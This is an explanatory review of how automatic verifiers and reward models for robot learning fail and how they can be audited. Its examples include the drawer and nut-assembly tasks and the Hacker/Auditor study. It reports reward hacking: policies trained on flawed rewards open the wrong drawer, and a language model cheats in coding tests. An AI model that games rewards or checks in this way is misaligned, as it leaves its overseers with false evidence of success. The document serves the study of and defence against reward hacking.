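The second verifier in the table below is closer to what video judges currently achieve. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 13 VLM-based detectors had a balanced accuracy of 0.77 on FailBench, a test of judging robot manipulation. If that detector is equally accurate on successes and failures, it accepts 77% of good policies and 23% of bad ones.

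| Good policies in the search | Good among accepted (90% and 10%) | Good among accepted (77% and 23%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 46% |
| 5% | 32% | 15% |
| 1% | 8% | 3% |

Even if the first verifier accepted every good policy, the share of accepted policies that are good would rise only from 32% to 34%. To raise that share to 90%, the verifier would have to accept no more than five of the 950 bad policies, or about 0.5% of them.

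A better generator also helps, because it raises the share of good policies among those the verifier checks. But a broad verifier is most needed on new and difficult tasks, where good policies are likely to be rarest.

### How search finds a verifier's mistakes

A verifier's error rate usually rises as the search gets larger, although the calculation above assumes it stays constant. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 fails in a way that earns a higher score than any real success. The chance of getting at least one such failure is 1.6% in a batch of 16 attempts, 33% in 400, and over 99% in 5,000. Since the search keeps the highest-scoring attempt, a larger search is more likely to select one of these failures.

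A verifier's errors matter even more when it supplies the reward during training. If it only ranks finished policies, a rare error may lead the search to make one wrong choice. During training, the policy shifts towards whatever scored well, so it repeats the wrongly rewarded behaviour more often and then refines it. Wan and colleagues therefore say that average accuracy can be enough for ranking, but a training reward must have no exploitable errors that a search can reach. Eureka's use of the task score falls between these cases, because the score ranks only about 80 policies per search, but the generator receives the results and revises the winner.

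*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a policy trained on a VLM's rewards for a nut-assembly task earned more and more reward without ever succeeding. Measuring the true success rate would reveal this failure.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a problem that is harder to notice. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, with Robometer's success estimate as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one rose by 10.9 points. With the simulator's own measure of completion as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.6 points, an increase that could be chance. RoboReward 8B had the same problem as Robometer.

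The policies behaved similarly on a physical arm. Wrong-drawer failures occurred in 8.3% of attempts before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer, and 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

A standard model of reward training shows how both outcomes can rise together:

new share = old share × exp(k × score) / average of exp(k × score)

Here k measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. The table gives every attempt its group's average score and sets k to 2, which roughly matches the amount of change in the experiment:

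| Outcome | Before | Average score | Predicted after | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drawer | 17.2% | 0.64 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 47.6% |

Robometer scored the correct drawer slightly higher than the wrong one, but both scored far above the overall average of 0.32, so training made both more common and the other failures less common. The usual accuracy test didn't reveal this because most failures were easy to recognise. Robometer's AUROC was 0.85 over all attempts but only 0.54, barely better than guessing, when separating successes from wrong-drawer failures. This is a problem for Wei's fourth condition, because a score can track quality well on average and still reinforce the wrong behaviour.

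Luo and colleagues turned the model into a test to run before training. A person or the simulator labels 120 to 512 attempts by the untrained policy, and the reward model scores them. If a type of failure scores above the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of them before training. One of these seven concerned a cube-stacking task, where wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the only arrangement the test had flagged. The test covers only failures that someone has thought to label, so it can miss behaviour that first appears during training.

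### Adding more varied failures to the training data

The most direct way to improve a learned verifier is to train it on more kinds of failure. Luo and colleagues recommend examples in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Robometer had already been trained on videos paired with the wrong task, but when the instruction named the upper drawer, it still gave higher scores for opening the middle one.

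A small verifier trained on labelled outcomes from the drawer task did better. It scored wrong-drawer failures below average, and training with it raised the success rate without making those failures more common. This is good evidence for collecting the right failures, but it comes from one task with simulator labels. Variety alone isn't enough, since RoboReward's artificial failures barely improved its ratings of real failures.

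Training a verifier for robot tasks may also change how it fails. In *SOLE-R1*, general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mostly because policies exploited them, while the specially trained model more often failed because its rewards were too flat or noisy to learn from. A flat reward wastes a training run, but it is less likely to make a bad policy look successful.

For tasks in simulation, Luo and colleagues found a fix that needs no new data. After each attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, renders the images again and has Robometer score the new images. The upper drawer then appears where it started, so opening it further no longer looks like progress. On the untrained policy's attempts, the average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the overall average. Success rose by 14.1 points with this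 reward, about as much as with the simulator's measure, and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. The fix works only where the simulator can move objects back, and it wouldn't detect a robot handling the right object badly.

### Writing a checking program for each task

A language model could write a new checking program for each task instead of relying on one verifier for everything. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests something similar for coding, where a model writes tests from the instructions and then searches for a program that passes them. Checking programs take little compute to run, and people can read them. But a program may test for the wrong thing. If the same model writes both the reward and the check, and it misreads "put the mug by the sink" as "in the sink", the two can agree and both be wrong.

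Wan and colleagues describe two systems, Code-as-Monitor and ReKep, in which a model writes constraints for a robot to satisfy. Code-as-Monitor tests whether its generated checks run, but neither system tests whether the constraints match the task. Eureka can rely on generated code because a separate task score measures the result. A generated check has no separate measure like this unless someone provides one.

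People make mistakes in these programs too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang et al., 2026) audited the hand-written success checks for 142 simulated manipulation tasks and found 61 defects in 49 of them. Forty of the defects made a check accept incomplete work. For example, the check for a bottle-shaking task passed a robot that only lifted the bottle. The other 21 made a check reject valid work, such as a stapler placed on its mat but turned by a few degrees.

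Their audit system, SimAudit, is also a possible answer to the question of who checks the checker:

1. A language model reads the instruction and writes down what a successful attempt requires. Separately, it reads the code and writes down what the check accepts.
2. It proposes up to four situations per task in which the two would disagree.
3. It creates each situation in the simulator and runs the original check.
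4. A second model looks at the images and the verdict, without seeing the code, and decides whether the verdict is wrong.

The first model proposed 568 situations, and the check gave the predicted verdict in 183 of them. The second model rejected about two-thirds of those. Two people confirmed all 61 final defects and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases. The reported defects are therefore reliable, but the audit doesn't measure how many others it missed.

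Song and colleagues then repaired the checks and rescored existing policies. Up to 9.1% of a policy's verdicts changed, but the ranking of the policies stayed the same on all three benchmarks. The effect on individual tasks could be much larger. In a bell-pressing task, the original check passed a gripper that stopped above the bell. After the repair, one policy's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, and another's to zero. A check with that flaw may be good enough to compare policies over many tasks, but as a training reward it would teach a robot to stop above the bell without touching it.

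SimAudit hasn't been tested on checks written by a language model, though the method doesn't depend on who wrote the code. A designer could have separate models write the reward and the check, audit the check with SimAudit, and confirm that it accepts a few demonstrations. That is much less work than writing a check by hand, but it still requires a simulator and a scene for every task.

### Verifying separate steps

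A narrow question, such as whether the gripper is holding the handle, is often easier to check than a whole task. *Real-Time Verification of Embodied Reasoning for Generative Skill Acquisition* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a system called VERGSA. A language model divides a task into steps and writes the training code and a success test for each step. Before the robot spends time learning new plans, a smaller model trained on the results of earlier plans predicts which new ones will work.

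The success rate rose from 67% to 91% on tasks that the smaller model hadn't trained on, and from 56% to 92% on new plans for familiar tasks. These are gains of 24 and 36 percentage points, though the paper reports them as 24% and 36%. The relative increases are 36% and 64%. General language models judging the same plans reached only 74% to 78% on the new tasks.

The experiment covered only 150 plans for 30 simulated tasks. The 91% came from the best of five ways of combining the step scores, and the other four gave 80% to 89%.

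More than half of the plans worked before any filtering, which makes verification much easier. If the reported rates are the share of accepted plans that succeeded, the filter multiplied the odds of success by about 5 on new tasks. If only 5% of the plans had worked before filtering, the same filter would have raised that share to only 21%.

The success tests are a more serious problem, because the language model that wrote the plans also wrote the tests. For "Knock On Door", one plan had the robot grasp the door, move it slightly and let go. Whether that counts as knocking depends on the generated test. VERGSA's verifier learns to predict which plans will pass such tests, so it can save a lot of training time, but it can't correct a test that doesn't match the task.

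### Searching for errors on purpose

If a search is going to find a verifier's errors anyway, it is better to find them before training a robot. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, did this for language models. One model, the Hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A second, the Auditor, learns to recognise the Hacker's tricks from the reward model's internal activity, and the Hacker in turn learns to avoid detection. When the final model trains, its reward is

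R × A^γ

where R is the original score, A is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how strict the system is. With γ = 1, an answer that scores 0.9 but has only a 10% chance of being genuine earns 0.09.

In a coding test with Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training raised the rate of cheating from 3.8% to 56.9%. Training with the Auditor kept the rate to 18.4%, and the model also solved slightly more problems. But it still cheated nearly five times as often as before training.

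These results are for text and code. A robot Hacker would have to act in a simulator, which makes each attempt slower, and someone would need a reliable way to tell its tricks from real successes. The nearest equivalents for robots are SimAudit, which looks for errors in code, and *CriticHack*, which tests for types of failure that people have already named.

Wan and colleagues propose another check, comparing the verifier used in training with a panel of verifiers that the policy has never trained against. If the training verifier's score rises by 0.30 and the panel's by 0.06, only a fifth of the gain appears in the panel's score. But the check works only if the panel's errors differ from the training verifier's. Robometer and RoboReward both scored the wrong drawer highly, so either one would probably have given a high score to a policy that had learned to exploit the other.

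### Spot checks by people and on hardware

A small number of trusted labels can correct an automatic verifier's average error. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, which pairs a few physical trials with simulated ones and shifts the simulated success rate by the average difference. The same method works when a video judge replaces the simulator and a person's labels replace the physical trials. Suppose the judge accepts 70% of 1,000 attempts. On another 100 attempts, which a person also labels, the judge wrongly accepts 14 and wrongly rejects two, so it overestimates success by 12 points. The corrected estimate is 58%, with a margin of error of about 8 points, slightly better than the margin of about 10 points from the 100 human labels alone.

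The correction applies only to attempts like the ones the person labelled. Once the policy trains against the judge, it produces different attempts, and the judge probably gets more of them wrong. The person therefore has to label a new sample after each round of training.

Spot checks also require many labels to show that errors are rare. The verifier in the earlier example had to accept no more than 0.5% of bad policies. To establish that with 95% confidence, a person would have to label about 600 bad policies and find that the verifier had rejected every one.

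Having a person or a physical test make the final decision takes much less work. In the same example, someone choosing policies at random would examine 20 on average to find a good one, but only about three if they chose from those the verifier accepts. A verifier whose acceptances are wrong two times out of three can therefore still save most of the work, as long as the search hasn't already learned to exploit it.
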